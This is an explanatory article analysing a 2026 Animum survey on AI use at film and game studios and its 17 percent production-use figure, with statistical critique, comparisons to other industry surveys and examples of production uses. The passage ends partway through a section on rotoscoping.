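# AI use in major film and game studios: the 2026 Animum survey and its 17 percent figure

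## What did the survey ask, and what did it find?

Animum Creativity Advanced School, a Spanish online school of digital art, surveyed how film and video game studios use artificial intelligence (AI). The trade press reported the results in August 2026. The headline result is that 17 percent of major studios use AI directly in production, while 63 percent of individual professionals already use it in their work. When the school asked what holds studios back, most respondents cited legal risk or a lack of control over the results, and few cited the limits of the technology.

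The figures come from *Только 17% крупных кино- и игровых студий используют ИИ в производстве* ("Only 17% of major film and game studios use AI in production"), an article published on 20 August 2026 by Sostav, a Russian news site for the marketing trade. Sostav credits the study to Animum and links to a report on it in the Spanish trade magazine El Publicista.

The 17 figure is a percentage, but the web addresses of the Spanish and Russian articles drop the percent sign, so anyone who sees only the link may conclude that 17 studios use AI. The singular verb in the Spanish address, *utiliza*, is a clue to the right reading, because Spanish allows it with a percentage but not with a count of 17 studios.

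### Animum and the people it asked

Animum trains artists for film and games. Animation Career Review's *Top 10 Professional Animation Training Programs in Spain* (2026) ranks it first in the country among schools offering courses that do not lead to a four-year degree. The ranking lists the school in Malaga, but all the teaching is online, in programs that last from 15 months to four years. AD Education's *Animum*, a promotional profile on the private education group's site, lists 600 students a year, from Spain and Latin America, and more than 200 teachers.

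The school's teachers are active professionals at some of the world's most important studios, according to *Animum 3D*, a course listing on the site of SideFX, which makes the effects software Houdini. This probably helps explain how a school in Malaga could survey people at companies that rarely discuss their methods in public. Sostav describes the respondents as 100 professionals from international companies, including ILM, DNEG, Sony, Netflix, Framestore, EA and Ubisoft. Several of these companies already had ties to the school. AD Education says that professionals from Double Negative, DNEG's former name, work with Animum, and that the school's graduates have found jobs at Ubisoft and Sony Pictures Imageworks. If the school found respondents through its own contacts, they may not be representative of the industry at large.

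The seven named companies do different kinds of work. ILM (Industrial Light & Magic), DNEG and Framestore make visual effects (VFX), which are images that artists create or alter by computer and combine with filmed footage. They work mostly as contractors, supplying shots for films that other companies own. Netflix commissions and produces films and series. EA (Electronic Arts) and Ubisoft develop and publish games, and Sony has businesses in both film and games. So "major studio" here includes both companies that own films and contractors that supply shots for them, and the two are not equally free to choose their tools.

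Animum used both a survey and interviews. This suits the subject because a questionnaire can show how many people use a tool but is a poor way to learn why their employer forbids it. Sostav mostly reports the numerical results.

### AI, generative AI and the pipeline

AI is a broad term. *Uso de la IA en la industria del entretenimiento* (2025), a report by the law firm ECIJA on AI in the entertainment industry, takes its definition from the European Union's AI Act. That definition covers systems that work with varying degrees of autonomy and can generate results such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect the physical or digital world. A program that predicts which specks in a computer-generated image are noise and removes them could qualify.

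Most of the public argument is about generative AI, a narrower category that produces new text, code, images, video, sound or 3D models, usually from a written request or an example. Sostav reports the 17 and 63 percent figures for AI in general, but mentions generative AI specifically when discussing bans. A studio could in principle count as an AI user because it uses noise-removal software, while forbidding its artists to generate images.

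A pipeline is the fixed sequence of steps, software and file formats that a studio uses to turn an idea into a finished film or game. For animation, *Animated Cinema and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Villén-Higueras and Expósito-Barea, 2026) lists concept design, modelling, rigging, lighting, animation and compositing among the stages. To create a character, for example, a concept artist draws it and a modeller builds the drawing as a 3D object. A rigger then adds a digital skeleton and controls, which an animator uses to make the character move. Lighting artists place virtual lamps around it, and a compositor layers the separate images into the finished frame. In VFX work, one of those layers is footage from a real camera. In a game, the character finally goes into a game engine instead, a program that redraws the picture as somebody plays, so the model must be simple enough for the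 player's machine to draw quickly.

At each step, one person hands over a file that the next person must be able to open and edit. Hundreds of people on a large production depend on these handovers, so studios are reluctant to adopt a new tool that disrupts them.

This is why it makes sense to separate production use of AI from individual use. Production use means that AI is an approved part of the studio's pipeline, so somebody has tested the tool, cleared it with the lawyers and decided where its output goes next. Individual use means that a person uses AI in their own work, whether or not the studio has adopted it. For example, an animator who asks ChatGPT to explain an error message is an individual user, because the question doesn't change the film's pipeline.

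Some cases fall between the two. Suppose a studio buys a coding assistant for its technical department, and the programmers use it to maintain the software that moves files between artists. The production depends on that code, but no AI output appears on screen. Two people in the same department might well disagree about whether the studio uses AI "directly in production".

### The gap between studios and their staff

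The gap between 17 and 63 percent seems less odd than it does in a headline because the first figure measures what studios have adopted and the second measures individual use at work. Sostav also reports that 15 percent of the professionals work at studios that ban generative AI completely.

By a rough estimate, at least 31 of the 63 respondents who use AI work at studios that have neither made AI part of production nor banned generative AI. The estimate assumes that the 17 percent stands for 17 of the 100 respondents, each reporting on their own employer. That is a guess, because the survey questioned people and the result is about studios. Even if all 17 use AI themselves, the other 46 users work at studios that have not made it part of production. If all 15 respondents under a ban use AI anyway, 31 users remain.

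Many of those studios are probably experimenting with AI. Advanced Television's *30% of consumers uncomfortable with GenAI in animation* (2025) covers an earlier report on film, television and streaming by the entertainment data company Luminate. That report found that major studios, VFX houses and animation companies were running research and development on AI tools, but most restricted their use on client projects because of copyright and legal risks. Such a company may have a capable AI team and impressive tests, and its staff could still truthfully answer that it does not use AI in production. The 17 percent figure therefore comes closer to measuring how many studios have allowed AI in paid work, and is a poor measure of how interested they are in it.

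### What respondents blamed

Fifty-seven percent of respondents named intellectual property and legislation as the main barrier to adoption in studios, and 55 percent named the lack of control over results. Only 10 percent named the limitations of the technology itself. Intellectual property here mainly means copyright, both who owns a generative model's output and whose work it was trained on. Lack of control means users cannot reliably get, repeat or correct a specific result.

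The three shares add up to 122 percent, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one answer, even though Sostav's wording is "main barrier". At least 12 percent must have named both the law and the lack of control, and the overlap could be much larger.

The gap between these two answers and the third is large enough to withstand many objections to the sample, but its meaning is less certain. An artist who cannot get a model to draw the same jacket twice could reasonably blame either a lack of control or the limits of the technology. The questionnaire listed these as separate answers, and the artists mostly preferred lack of control. The 10 percent figure for technical limits probably means that few professionals think the tools are too weak to be worth having, and that the complaint is about controlling them. It does not mean that the other nine in ten are satisfied with what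 the tools can do.

### Tools and tasks

OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most used tool, at 76 percent, followed by Google's Gemini at 61 percent and Anthropic's Claude at 35 percent. These shares overlap too, since at least 37 percent must use both ChatGPT and Gemini.

The figures for individual tools are also hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Sostav reports that 76 percent of those surveyed use ChatGPT, yet only 63 percent of the professionals use AI in their work. People may have counted the ChatGPT they use at home, or the school may have put the question only to those who had already said they use AI. In the second case, about 48 of the 100 respondents use ChatGPT, about 38 use Gemini and about 22 use Claude. The ranking stays the same, but the figure doesn't reliably support the claim that three quarters of film and game professionals use ChatGPT at work.

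All three are general-purpose assistants, not specialist film or game software. That fits Sostav's report that the professionals use AI most actively for support work, such as automating technical processes and writing code and scripts, and less for finished visual content. Scripts here are small programs. A typical one might rename several thousand image files, or check that every shot in a sequence has the right number of frames. Studios need many of them, and audiences never see them. They are also comparatively easy to check, because the person who asked for a script can run it on a copy of the files and see whether it works.

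For generating images, Sostav singles out ComfyUI, a program in which the user connects processing steps into a diagram and can rearrange them. Sostav says its appeal is that it runs locally, which gives a studio better control over the confidentiality of its projects. An online assistant normally sends whatever the user types or uploads to the provider's servers. That alone can rule a tool out for an artist working on an unreleased film, whose designs may be strictly secret.

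The survey also compares areas of work, though Sostav gives no percentages for them. AI is spreading fastest in VFX, while character animation remains one of the hardest areas to bring it into. VFX includes a lot of laborious repair, such as erasing a safety wire from a shot frame by frame, where there is a clear right answer and the artist can quickly see whether the software got it right. An animated character has to act, and a director may ask for the same gesture with a slightly longer hesitation and nothing else changed, which is difficult for a generative model to do.

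### The forecast for 2031

Despite the obstacles, 85 percent of respondents believe AI will be part of the production of high-budget films and video games by 2031, according to Sostav.

The 17 percent and 85 percent figures measure different things, so together they don't predict a fivefold rise in five years. Seventeen percent is an estimate of how many studios use AI in production now, while 85 percent is the share of people who agree with a statement about the future. That statement, at least as Sostav words it, does not specify how many productions would have to use AI or for what. Someone who expects every blockbuster to contain generated shots could agree with it. So could someone who expects AI to go on writing scripts and sorting files, now with the studio's approval, while artists make every final image (one that the audience sees in the released work) much as they do today.

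## How far can the 17 percent be trusted?

The 17 percent figure is good evidence that few of the people Animum asked see AI as an approved part of production where they work. It is much weaker evidence of the share of studios that have approved AI, because Animum questioned 100 people and the press coverage does not give the number of studios they work for.

### From people to studios

Sostav describes the 17 percent as a share of studios. The web address of the Spanish article does too, so the wording probably came from Animum or El Publicista and not from a Russian translator. The simplest explanation for the figure is that 17 of the 100 people surveyed said their studio uses AI in production. That would make it a share of respondents, and the share of studios could be quite different.

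The same 17 percent figure could come from very different shares of studios using AI. Suppose the 100 respondents work at 20 studios and all answer correctly. If two studios use AI in production and employ nine and eight of the respondents, 17 people say yes, and the true share of studios is 2 in 20, or 10 percent. If eight studios use it, with seven employing two respondents each and the eighth employing three, 17 people still say yes, but the share is 8 in 20, or 40 percent.

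Two employees of the same company could also truthfully give opposite answers. A company the size of Ubisoft runs many projects at once, and only one of the two may work on a game that uses AI. To turn their answers into a result about Ubisoft, Animum would need a rule, such as counting the company if anyone says yes.

Animum may have had such a rule and counted companies after all. If so, its respondents must have come from at least 12 companies. Sostav names seven employers and indicates that there were others, and from seven upward, 12 is the smallest total that can produce 17 percent, with two companies out of 12. The figure could therefore represent just two companies, and a third would have raised it to 25 percent.

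Other research gives more direct evidence about studios. The European Commission's *AI in the European Media Industry Outlook* reports the share of companies that use AI. VGC's *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI* (2026) covers a games industry study based on 101 confidential interviews with senior studio leaders, who can answer for a whole studio more easily than an animator can.

### Sampling error

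Even as a share of people, 17 percent depends partly on chance, since a different 100 professionals would have given a somewhat different result. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval. The American statistician Edwin Wilson devised a method of calculating the interval that works well for small samples and low percentages. It finds the true shares that could plausibly have produced 17 yeses in 100 answers.

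Suppose the true share is 25 percent. Random samples of 100 people will scatter around that value, and the typical distance, called the standard error, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 / 100, or about 4.3 percentage points. Roughly 95 percent of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, or 8.5 points. A result of 17 percent is 8 points away, so 25 percent remains plausible. If the true share were 30 percent, roughly 95 percent of samples would fall within 9 points of it, and 17 percent is 13 points away, which rules out 30 percent.

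Wilson's formula finds the exact ends of the range without trial and error. Here p is the observed share, n is the number of respondents and z is 1.96:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 17 out of 100, the centre is (0.17 + 0.0192) / 1.0384, which is 0.1822. The half-width is 1.96 × √(0.001411 + 0.000096) / 1.0384, or 0.0733. The range is therefore about 11 to 26 percent.

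The same calculation gives a range of about 53 to 72 percent for the 63 percent who use AI in their own work. The two ranges are far apart, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between individual use and production use.

Chance could easily explain the order of the two main barriers, though. Intellectual property and legislation were named by 57 percent (range about 47 to 66 percent), and lack of control by 55 percent (about 45 to 64 percent). Because the same people gave both answers, a more direct test is to look only at those who named one barrier but not the other, since the rest don't affect which one leads. The evidence for a ranking is strongest if all 55 people who named lack of control also named the legal barrier, and two more named only the legal barrier. Even then, if the barriers were equally common, those two people would both fall on the same side half the time. With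 any smaller overlap, the evidence is weaker still. Sostav's figures therefore don't show that legal risk is a bigger obstacle than lack of control, but they do put both well ahead of technical limits.

### How the school found its respondents

All these ranges assume a random sample, in which every professional at a major studio had the same chance of being asked. That is hard to achieve without a list of those professionals. When SGAE, the Spanish society that collects royalties for composers and other authors, surveyed its members about AI in music, it was able to compare the respondents with its whole membership and found the two profiles equivalent. It also gave its sampling error for the least favourable case, an even split between two answers. In that case, the error for 100 respondents would be about 10 points either way.

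Sostav does not report how Animum recruited its 100 professionals. The school has twice as many teachers as the survey had respondents, and they work in the industry, so it could have recruited all the respondents from its own staff. If it did, the result mostly reflects what people see in the departments the school teaches, such as modelling, animation, lighting and compositing. The sample would probably include few producers, lawyers or machine-learning engineers, who might know of AI projects that the artists have never seen.

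It is hard to tell whether this would raise or lower the 17 percent. Artists who teach a traditional craft may work in the parts of a studio where AI has made the least progress, which would lower the figure. But people who teach software for a living may be quicker than their colleagues to try new tools and get them approved. People with strong opinions for or against AI may also have been more willing to answer. A bigger sample from the same contacts would reduce chance error, but it would not remove any of these biases.

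Contacts also tend to come in groups, because people recommend their colleagues. Five colleagues who correctly describe the same studio provide no more information about studios than one would. If the 20 studios in the earlier example had five respondents each, and colleagues always agreed, the question about production would have only 20 independent answers. Using 20 instead of 100 in Wilson's formula widens the range for 17 percent to about 6 to 38 percent, even if Animum had picked the studios at random.

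### Do the figures fit together?

Respondents could name more than one "main barrier", so many of the 57 percent who named intellectual property and legislation may have considered something else more important.

The mismatch between ChatGPT use (76 percent) and AI use at work (63 percent) is harder to explain. If both figures describe the same people, sampling error can't account for it, so either the two questions differed or Animum asked a smaller group about tools.

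If Animum based one question's results on a smaller group without saying so, it could have done the same for the 17 percent. For example, it may have left out everyone who didn't know whether their studio uses AI in production. If 40 of 100 people didn't know and 10 of the other 60 said yes, the result would round to 17 percent.

If 17 percent of respondents work at studios with AI in production and another 15 percent work at studios that ban generative AI, 68 percent belong to neither group. That share could be larger, because a studio that bans generative AI but uses AI for noise removal would be in both groups. If all 15 respondents under a ban worked at such studios, 83 percent would belong to neither group.

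Some of these people probably work at companies that test AI but restrict it on client projects, a practice Advanced Television reported was common in 2025. Others may need permission for each project or have no policy to follow, and some may not know.

### What an employee can see

Respondents are the best available source on their own habits, so the 63 percent figure is the easiest to trust, as long as people felt free to answer honestly. They should also know about bans, since a ban has little effect unless staff are told about it. Their complaint about lack of control probably comes from trying the tools themselves. They are less able to judge legal risk, and many of the 57 percent may be repeating what their employer told them.

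The question about production is harder because one person has to describe a whole company. People can be unaware of even basic facts about their studio. In *The state of Animation & VFX Pipelines*, a survey by the software vendor AYON, 37 percent did not know how much their studio spends on its pipeline. (AYON presents this as a share of studios, making the same inference from people to companies.) Artists are more likely to know which tools they are allowed to use than what those tools cost, but they may know little about other departments.

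Secrecy makes this worse. According to Bahamonde (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood*, the film industry rejects AI in public and adopts it in secret. Bahamonde cites a Los Angeles Times investigation which found that almost 30 of the 250 vacancies at the main studios in late June involved AI. An animator could work near one of those new teams without knowing what it does.

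Netflix, one of the named employers, says it has released more than 300 titles that used generative AI, as *Netflix presume de haber estrenado más de 300 contenidos con IA generativa* (Cazallas, 2026) reported a month before the survey made the news. Its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, was speaking to investors unhappy with the company's recent numbers, so he had a reason to play up the technology. Even so, the correct survey answer for Netflix as a whole appears to be yes, though an employee whose own project used no AI could have answered no in good faith.

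The respondents' limited view of their studios has probably made the 17 percent too low. Someone who works with an approved AI tool every day knows that the studio uses AI in production, but someone who has never seen one can't be sure that it doesn't, so a no is less reliable than a yes. Some respondents may have wrongly answered yes, for instance because they mistook an experiment for an approved tool, but such errors are probably less common.

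### The school's interest

Animum also stands to gain from the results and the press coverage of them. It sells training for jobs in film and games, and AD Education advertises that 80 percent of its students find work. A low figure for AI in production reassures applicants who fear that studios will soon stop hiring artists. The forecast that AI will be part of big productions by 2031 gives working artists a reason to come back for another course.

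The school's interest in the result is a reason to want to see the method, but it is not evidence that anybody adjusted the numbers. According to SideFX, the school adapts its programs to studios' needs, so it also has a reason to want accurate answers. Its interest is more likely to have affected smaller decisions, such as how to word a question or which result to put first. "Most film and game professionals already use AI" would have summarized the same answers equally accurately but left a very different impression.

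### The missing details

Animum could settle most of these doubts without new research. The most useful detail it could publish is the number of studios covered, with the number of respondents and yes answers at each. It could do this without naming the studios, and readers could then work out whether the 17 percent corresponds to closer to 10 or 40 percent of them.

The questionnaire would show what Animum meant by "directly in production", whether respondents could answer "don't know", and who received each question. It would probably also resolve the puzzle about ChatGPT. Readers could better judge the bias if they knew how Animum recruited respondents, how many of them teach or studied at the school, and how many people declined to take part, though the sample would still not be random.

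The survey's dates matter more here than for most subjects, because a studio that was only testing a tool when its staff replied may have approved it since. Sostav published its article in August 2026, but the answers could be months older.

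## Why do other surveys report much higher use?

Other surveys report higher figures mainly because they count more kinds of AI use. Animum's 17 percent is the share of studios that use AI directly in production. Some surveys count a studio if anyone there uses AI at any stage of the work, and others count individuals, including people who only use a chatbot for research. Results from 2026 for games alone range from 29 to 94 percent. Film has fewer surveys, and most of their figures date from 2024 or earlier.

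### The VAIA report

The 94 percent comes from VAIA, a study of game studios that the consultancy Vivrato published in October 2026. Adam Boyes, a former PlayStation executive, founded Vivrato two years earlier. Vivrato conducted 101 confidential interviews between April and September, mostly with leaders of studios based in North America and Europe. According to VGC, every interview used the same 44 questions and covered nine stages of production, from the first concept to running and making money from a released game.

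Ninety-seven percent of the leaders had used AI in some form, and 94 percent said their studio uses it in at least one of the nine stages. When the interviewers asked them to rate out of 10 how deeply their production pipeline relies on AI, 52 percent chose 3 or lower. The median was 3, and only 7 percent chose 9 or 10, according to The Gaming Era's *Maioria absoluta dos estúdios na Europa e América do Norte* (2026).

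Use varies by type of work. It is highest in code and engineering (86 percent), general productivity (83 percent), concepts and pre-production (79 percent), and design and prototyping (68 percent). Art, assets and animation reach 60 percent, and quality assurance 57 percent. 24 Канал's *Скільки ігрових студій використовують штучний інтелект у розробці ігор* (2026) adds story and world-building at 55 percent, and puts analytics, player data and monetization last. The 60 percent for art may include work that players never see. 24 Канал describes a game whose store page discloses AI content, but its developers say this is temporary art that they will replace before release.

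Vivrato also defined AI broadly, counting six kinds: generative AI, traditional machine learning, automation, AI agents, models a studio has adjusted with its own data, and models that look up documents before they answer. Boyes's two examples from outside generative AI were a model that predicts which players will quit and rules-based automation in testing. Rules-based automation follows instructions that a person wrote. A program that walks a character into every wall of a level to look for gaps could qualify, though many developers wouldn't call it AI.

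European studios appear to be ahead of North American ones. Their leaders reported an average depth of 4.2, against 3.5 in North America, and 70 percent of them reported AI in art, assets and animation, against 53 percent. That 17-point gap could still be due to chance. If everyone interviewed came from these two regions, the overall figure of 60 percent implies about 41 Europeans and 60 North Americans. The standard error of the gap is then √(0.70 × 0.30/41 + 0.53 × 0.47/60), or 9.6 points, so the margin of error is about 19 points even for a random sample.

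Vivrato's sample wasn't random. Leaders who agree to a long private conversation about AI may be keener on it than those who decline. Vivrato also sells studios reports based on the data and offers to help them decide how deeply to integrate AI, so it benefits from a result in which nearly every studio has started using AI but few have integrated it deeply. The company says independent games industry analysts checked the research.

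### Surveys of game developers

The Game Developers Conference (GDC), an annual industry gathering, surveys individuals instead of studios. Its latest survey, from November 2026, drew more than 2,600 game professionals from 69 countries (Takahashi, 2026, *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption*). Forty percent of respondents use generative AI in their work, up from 36 percent in the previous edition, according to GamesRadar+'s *More game devs are using gen AI compared to last year*.

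About 63 percent of the respondents live in the United States. AI use is 44 percent outside the country, which implies about 38 percent inside it. Use varies more by type of game. *遊戲開發者大會報告* (林, 2026) reports 70 percent at studios that make only mobile games and 58 percent in teams that make free-to-play games. Neither group has much in common with a studio that spends years on one expensive console game.

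Most of this use does not reach the player. 73 percent use generative AI for research and brainstorming and 56 percent for generating or debugging code, but only 8 percent use it for production art or final game assets. If GDC put this question only to people who use the tools, as it did in the previous edition, that is 8 percent of 40 percent, or about 3 percent of everyone surveyed. On the narrowest reading of "directly in production", GDC's figure is therefore lower than Animum's 17 percent.

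The previous edition, *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), is more useful for comparison with studios because GDC also asked its roughly 2,300 respondents whether generative AI tools "are used at your company or in your department". Fifty-two percent said yes, 35 percent said no and 13 percent were unsure. Among respondents who don't use AI themselves, 35 percent said their company or department does.

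The GDC and Animum surveys found similar rates of bans. In the same edition of the GDC survey, 16 percent of respondents said their company doesn't allow any generative AI tools, compared with 15 percent in Animum's survey. Bans are easy to ask about because there is little room to disagree about what the word means.

GDC's figures may also help explain why more of Animum's respondents seemed to use ChatGPT than used AI at all. GDC asked only generative AI users which tools they used, and 74 percent named ChatGPT, close to Animum's 76 percent. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Animum also asked only AI users about tools.

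Results from other surveys of developers vary widely. The Computer Entertainment Suppliers Association (CESA), the Japanese games industry body, surveyed developers at member companies such as Capcom, Sega and Sony earlier in 2026. TechSpot's *Almost 86% of Japanese game developers are using AI in their workflows* (2026) reports that 63 percent use generative AI daily and another 22.8 percent occasionally, up from a combined 51 percent a year earlier. Almost all of them denied putting AI output into their code and said they mostly use the tools to find errors and automate tests.

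Outlook Respawn's *AI in video games* covers a survey in which the share of developers using generative AI rose by 12 percentage points to 36 percent in 2025, then fell to 29 percent in 2026. In a 2025 survey by Google Cloud, which sells AI services, 90 percent of developers were already building generative AI into their work. That survey sampled 615 developers in five markets, according to Game Industry Library. Even so, 63 percent of them were worried about intellectual property and data ownership, compared with the 57 percent of Animum's respondents who named intellectual property and legislation as a barrier.

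### Surveys of film and television

The European Media Industry Outlook, which the European Commission published in September 2025, reports that 51 percent of video game companies and 38 percent of audiovisual companies used "AI-based tools and solutions" in 2024. The uses include animation and visual effects, but also data analytics and automatic labels that make footage easier to find, so a company that uses AI only to index its archive could presumably count as a user. The figures also cover companies in general, so they may have little bearing on the few very large companies that Animum had in mind.

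The film survey whose question is closest to Animum's is small. From October 2023, the Flanders Audiovisual Fund, which gives public money to Belgian film, television, games and podcasts, asked applicants about AI when they first applied, at the first payment and at the last payment for each project. Cineuropa's *El Flanders Audiovisual Fund publica un informe* reports that 22.2 percent of those who answered at the last payment had used AI in the project, while 28 percent of first-time applicants intended to. The fund analysed the answers in July 2024, nine months after the survey began, so the two groups were probably mostly different projects, and the lower figure at the last payment is weak evidence that people abandoned their plans.

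The Flemish fund asked applicants about a specific film, so AI use elsewhere in the company, such as a chatbot in marketing, didn't count. The resulting figure is close to Animum's 17 percent, even though the fund counted ten categories of AI and text generation was the most common. But these were publicly funded projects in a small market, the tools have changed enormously since 2024, and many respondents were unsure what counted as AI.

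More recent research on film gives no percentage. *Animation + AI* (2025) draws on more than 30 interviews that Luminate held between March and July 2025. Participants included Framestore, one of the employers in Animum's survey, as well as Aardman, Cartoon Saloon and the union The Animation Guild. Luminate's summary describes studios only as "evaluating" generative AI. That is consistent with a low figure for approved use, but it is as consistent with 30 percent as with 5 percent.

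### The surveys side by side

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as AI | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animum, August 2026 | 100 film and game professionals | AI in general | The studio uses it directly in production | 17% |
| VAIA, October 2026 | 101 game studio leaders, mostly in North America and Europe | Six kinds, including machine learning and automation | The studio uses it in at least one of nine stages | 94% |
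| GDC, November 2026 | More than 2,600 game professionals, 63% of them in the US | Generative AI | The person uses it for work | 40% |
| *2026 State of the Game Industry* | More than 2,300 game professionals | Generative AI | The person's company or department uses it | 52% |
| CESA, September 2026 | Developers at Japanese member companies | Generative AI | The person uses it in game development | 85.8% |
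| European Media Industry Outlook, 2024 data | EU media companies | "AI-based tools and solutions" | The company uses them | 51% in games, 38% in audiovisual |
| Flanders Audiovisual Fund, 2023–24 | Applicants for public funding | Ten categories, including text | The project used AI | 22.2% |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | 615 game developers in five markets | Generative AI | Developers are building it into their work | 90% |

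### How 94 percent and 17 percent can both be true

Chance does not explain the gap between the two surveys. Wilson's formula for sampling error gives a range of about 88 to 97 percent for VAIA's result and 11 to 26 percent for Animum's.

Much of the gap comes from counting studios that have at least one user. Suppose 40 percent of developers use generative AI, as in GDC's survey, and each decides independently. The chance that nobody in a team of five uses it is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, so about 92 percent of such teams would have at least one user, as would over 99 percent of teams of ten. The true shares would be lower because colleagues share an employer, who may pay for the tools or forbid them. Still, a survey that counts studios with any AI use can produce a figure above 90 percent in an industry where most people don't use it.

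VAIA's results depend heavily on how deep AI use must be to count. While 94 percent of the leaders reported AI in at least one stage, 48 percent rated its depth at 4 or higher and only 7 percent at 9 or 10. A cut-off somewhere between 4 and 9 would probably bring VAIA's result close to Animum's 17 percent. But nothing suggests that Animum's respondents had such a cut-off in mind, and depth is not the same as approval. A studio whose only AI is a tested and approved coding assistant might rate itself at 1 and could still reasonably say it uses AI in production.

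Answers to these surveys can differ even within a single company. In a hypothetical game studio with 300 staff, programmers have a licensed coding assistant, a model predicts which players will quit, and artists are not allowed to generate anything that ends up in the game. The head of the studio would tell Vivrato that AI is in use in at least two stages, and might rate its depth at 2. An animator there who looks things up in ChatGPT would count as a user in GDC's survey, but could truthfully tell Animum that the studio doesn't use AI directly in production.

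A similar pattern seems to be common. *Beyond Copy-and-Paste* (Ahmed, 2026), a study for the Wharton School, drew on 20 interviews at game studios of all sizes in the United States and the European Union. The studios began by giving tools to individuals and automating tasks that were easy to automate, then struggled when the work became more complicated. All the studios had adopted some AI, so the interviews can't show how common adoption is, but they help explain how it could be almost universal and still shallow.

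Ahmed found the most dramatic results at studios built around AI from the start. Small teams of generalists replaced departments of specialists, and work cycles shrank from months to weeks. A company like ILM or Ubisoft can't easily copy that because it already has specialist departments and a pipeline connecting them.

Vivrato's broad definition of AI may matter less than it seems, though The Gaming Era suggests it as a possible reason why VAIA's figure is so much higher than GDC's. VAIA's leaders most often named code and general productivity, areas where chatbots and coding assistants, which are generative AI, are already popular. If Vivrato had asked only about generative AI, its figure would probably have been somewhat lower but still far above 17 percent.

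### What remains unexplained

GDC's 52 percent is the hardest result to reconcile with Animum's. GDC also questioned staff, and it asked only about generative AI, which should have made its figure lower. Part of the difference must come from the phrase "at your company or in your department" in GDC's question, which covers marketing and office work. GDC's sample also included people at publishers, marketing firms and support companies, 58 percent of whom use AI themselves, compared with 30 percent at game studios. If Animum's survey had no "don't know" option, unsure respondents may have answered no. But 13 percent of GDC's respondents were unsure, and adding 13 points to Animum's figure only brings it to 30 percent.

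The mix of industries can't explain the whole gap with VAIA either. If half of Animum's respondents worked in film and all of them said no, the 17 yeses would all come from the 50 who work in games. That would be 34 percent, still about a third of VAIA's figure.

Animum reports higher individual use than GDC, however. It found that 63 percent of professionals use AI in their work, about twice GDC's 30 percent for people at game studios. Part of the gap may arise because Animum asked about AI in general, which would include anyone who uses noise-removal software, and people who teach digital art may also try new tools sooner than most. The higher figure makes it unlikely that Animum simply surveyed artists who were unusually hostile to AI, since they should also have reported less AI use in their own work.

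Location doesn't explain much of the difference. Animum is a Spanish school, but the companies Sostav names are mostly based in North America or Britain or have offices around the world, and their staff could be almost anywhere. If most respondents worked in Europe, the studio figure might be expected to be higher, since GDC found more use outside the United States and VAIA found more in Europe.

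Animum's result can be compared with other recent surveys only for games, because none of them gives the percentage of major film studios or VFX houses that have approved AI for production.

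## What do film and game studios use AI for?

Film and game studios use AI mostly to try out ideas and to write code. They use it less often to make images that audiences see, though Netflix, Amazon and the Spanish streaming service Movistar Plus+ have all released series with generated footage, usually a few minutes or a few dozen shots in a much longer work.

*The limits of disruption* (Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Auckland University of Technology, found that AI was useful mainly for early ideas, quick visualisations, prototypes and technical decisions, and that studios rarely used it for finished images. The researchers interviewed 12 VFX artists with credits on Hollywood productions, of whom five worked in-house, six were freelancers and one owned a studio. Recruitment was difficult because many potential participants were frustrated with the state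 of the industry, so the researchers also analysed 26 news articles from the first half of 2025. The interviews give detail that a percentage can't about how the tools fit into a working day, but 12 people can't represent the global industry, as the researchers acknowledge, and the news articles predate the productions of 2026.

### Planning a film

Before filming starts, studios mostly use AI to make pictures that help people decide what they want. A director or concept artist describes a setting, an image generator produces a dozen versions, and somebody picks one to develop. The articles in the Auckland study also mention "moving mood boards", which help a team visualise a scene. Audiences don't see this material directly. An artist still has to turn the chosen picture into a set or a 3D model, because a flat image doesn't show the back of an object or how its parts move.

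That work can use up the time saved. The studio owner in the study, whom the researchers call Julian, said AI-generated designs helped win initial approval for a project, but artists then "had to rebuild everything properly" in their usual software.

Storyboards, which sketch a film shot by shot, are another early use. Dueñas Mohedas and Jiménez Alcarria (2025) report in *La integración de inteligencia artificial generativa en el flujo de trabajo* that film-makers widely use image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E to draw storyboards from a script and written instructions. The practice is still contentious, and Martin Scorsese drew criticism in 2026 after talking about AI storyboards, according to Piwoński (2026) in *AI coraz śmielej wkracza do Hollywood*.

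The next step is previsualisation, a rough animated version of a scene that the crew uses to plan camera moves and timing. An AI-generated clip can suggest the mood of a chase, but it's less useful for checking whether the camera crane will fit in the street, which requires a model built to scale.

AI also helps with planning, even when it generates no images. Julian used it to decide whether a shot needed a full 3D environment or only flat images placed at different depths. The researchers give a similar example, in which a supervisor notices that distant buildings look blurred in a computer-generated shot. Several settings could be responsible, and a senior artist might have to leave other work to run tests and find the right one. The supervisor can instead discuss the possible causes with an AI model and test only the most likely ones. In this example, the workaround was to place photographs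 of real buildings behind the 3D ones. Conversations like this may partly explain why general assistants such as ChatGPT lead Animum's list of tools.

### Why code and scripts lead

Animum's respondents use AI most actively for technical automation, code and scripts, according to Sostav. These tasks suit AI because the results can be easy to test and correct. For example, a compositor who wants to check 200 shots for missing frames can ask a chatbot for a short script that reads the file names in each folder and lists any gaps in the numbering. As a first test, the compositor can delete frame 57 from a copy of one folder and check that the script reports it missing. If the script also reports a missing frame 0, because it counts from 0 and the studio counts from 1, the compositor can fix the error by changing one number.

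The script will also do the same thing every time it runs. Narayan and colleagues explain in an earlier manuscript of their Auckland study that professional VFX pipelines depend on determinism, meaning that the same input reliably gives the same output. Without it, artists can't compare versions of a shot or safely build on each other's work. A chatbot may write a different script each time, but the studio only needs to keep one that works. After that, the chatbot's unpredictability no longer matters, because the script is an ordinary program. A generated image is harder to correct than a script, because changing one part often means generating the whole picture again.

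The audience never receives such a script, so a question about who owns it is unlikely to delay a film's release. But a test catches only the errors that somebody thought of, and a script that overwrites the wrong folder could set a production back several days.

### Clean-up

After filming, artists spend a lot of time preparing the footage for effects. One of the most tedious jobs is rotoscoping, which means tracing a moving person or object to separate it from the background. A five-second shot has 120 frames at the usual 24 frames per second, and the outline has to fit in every one.

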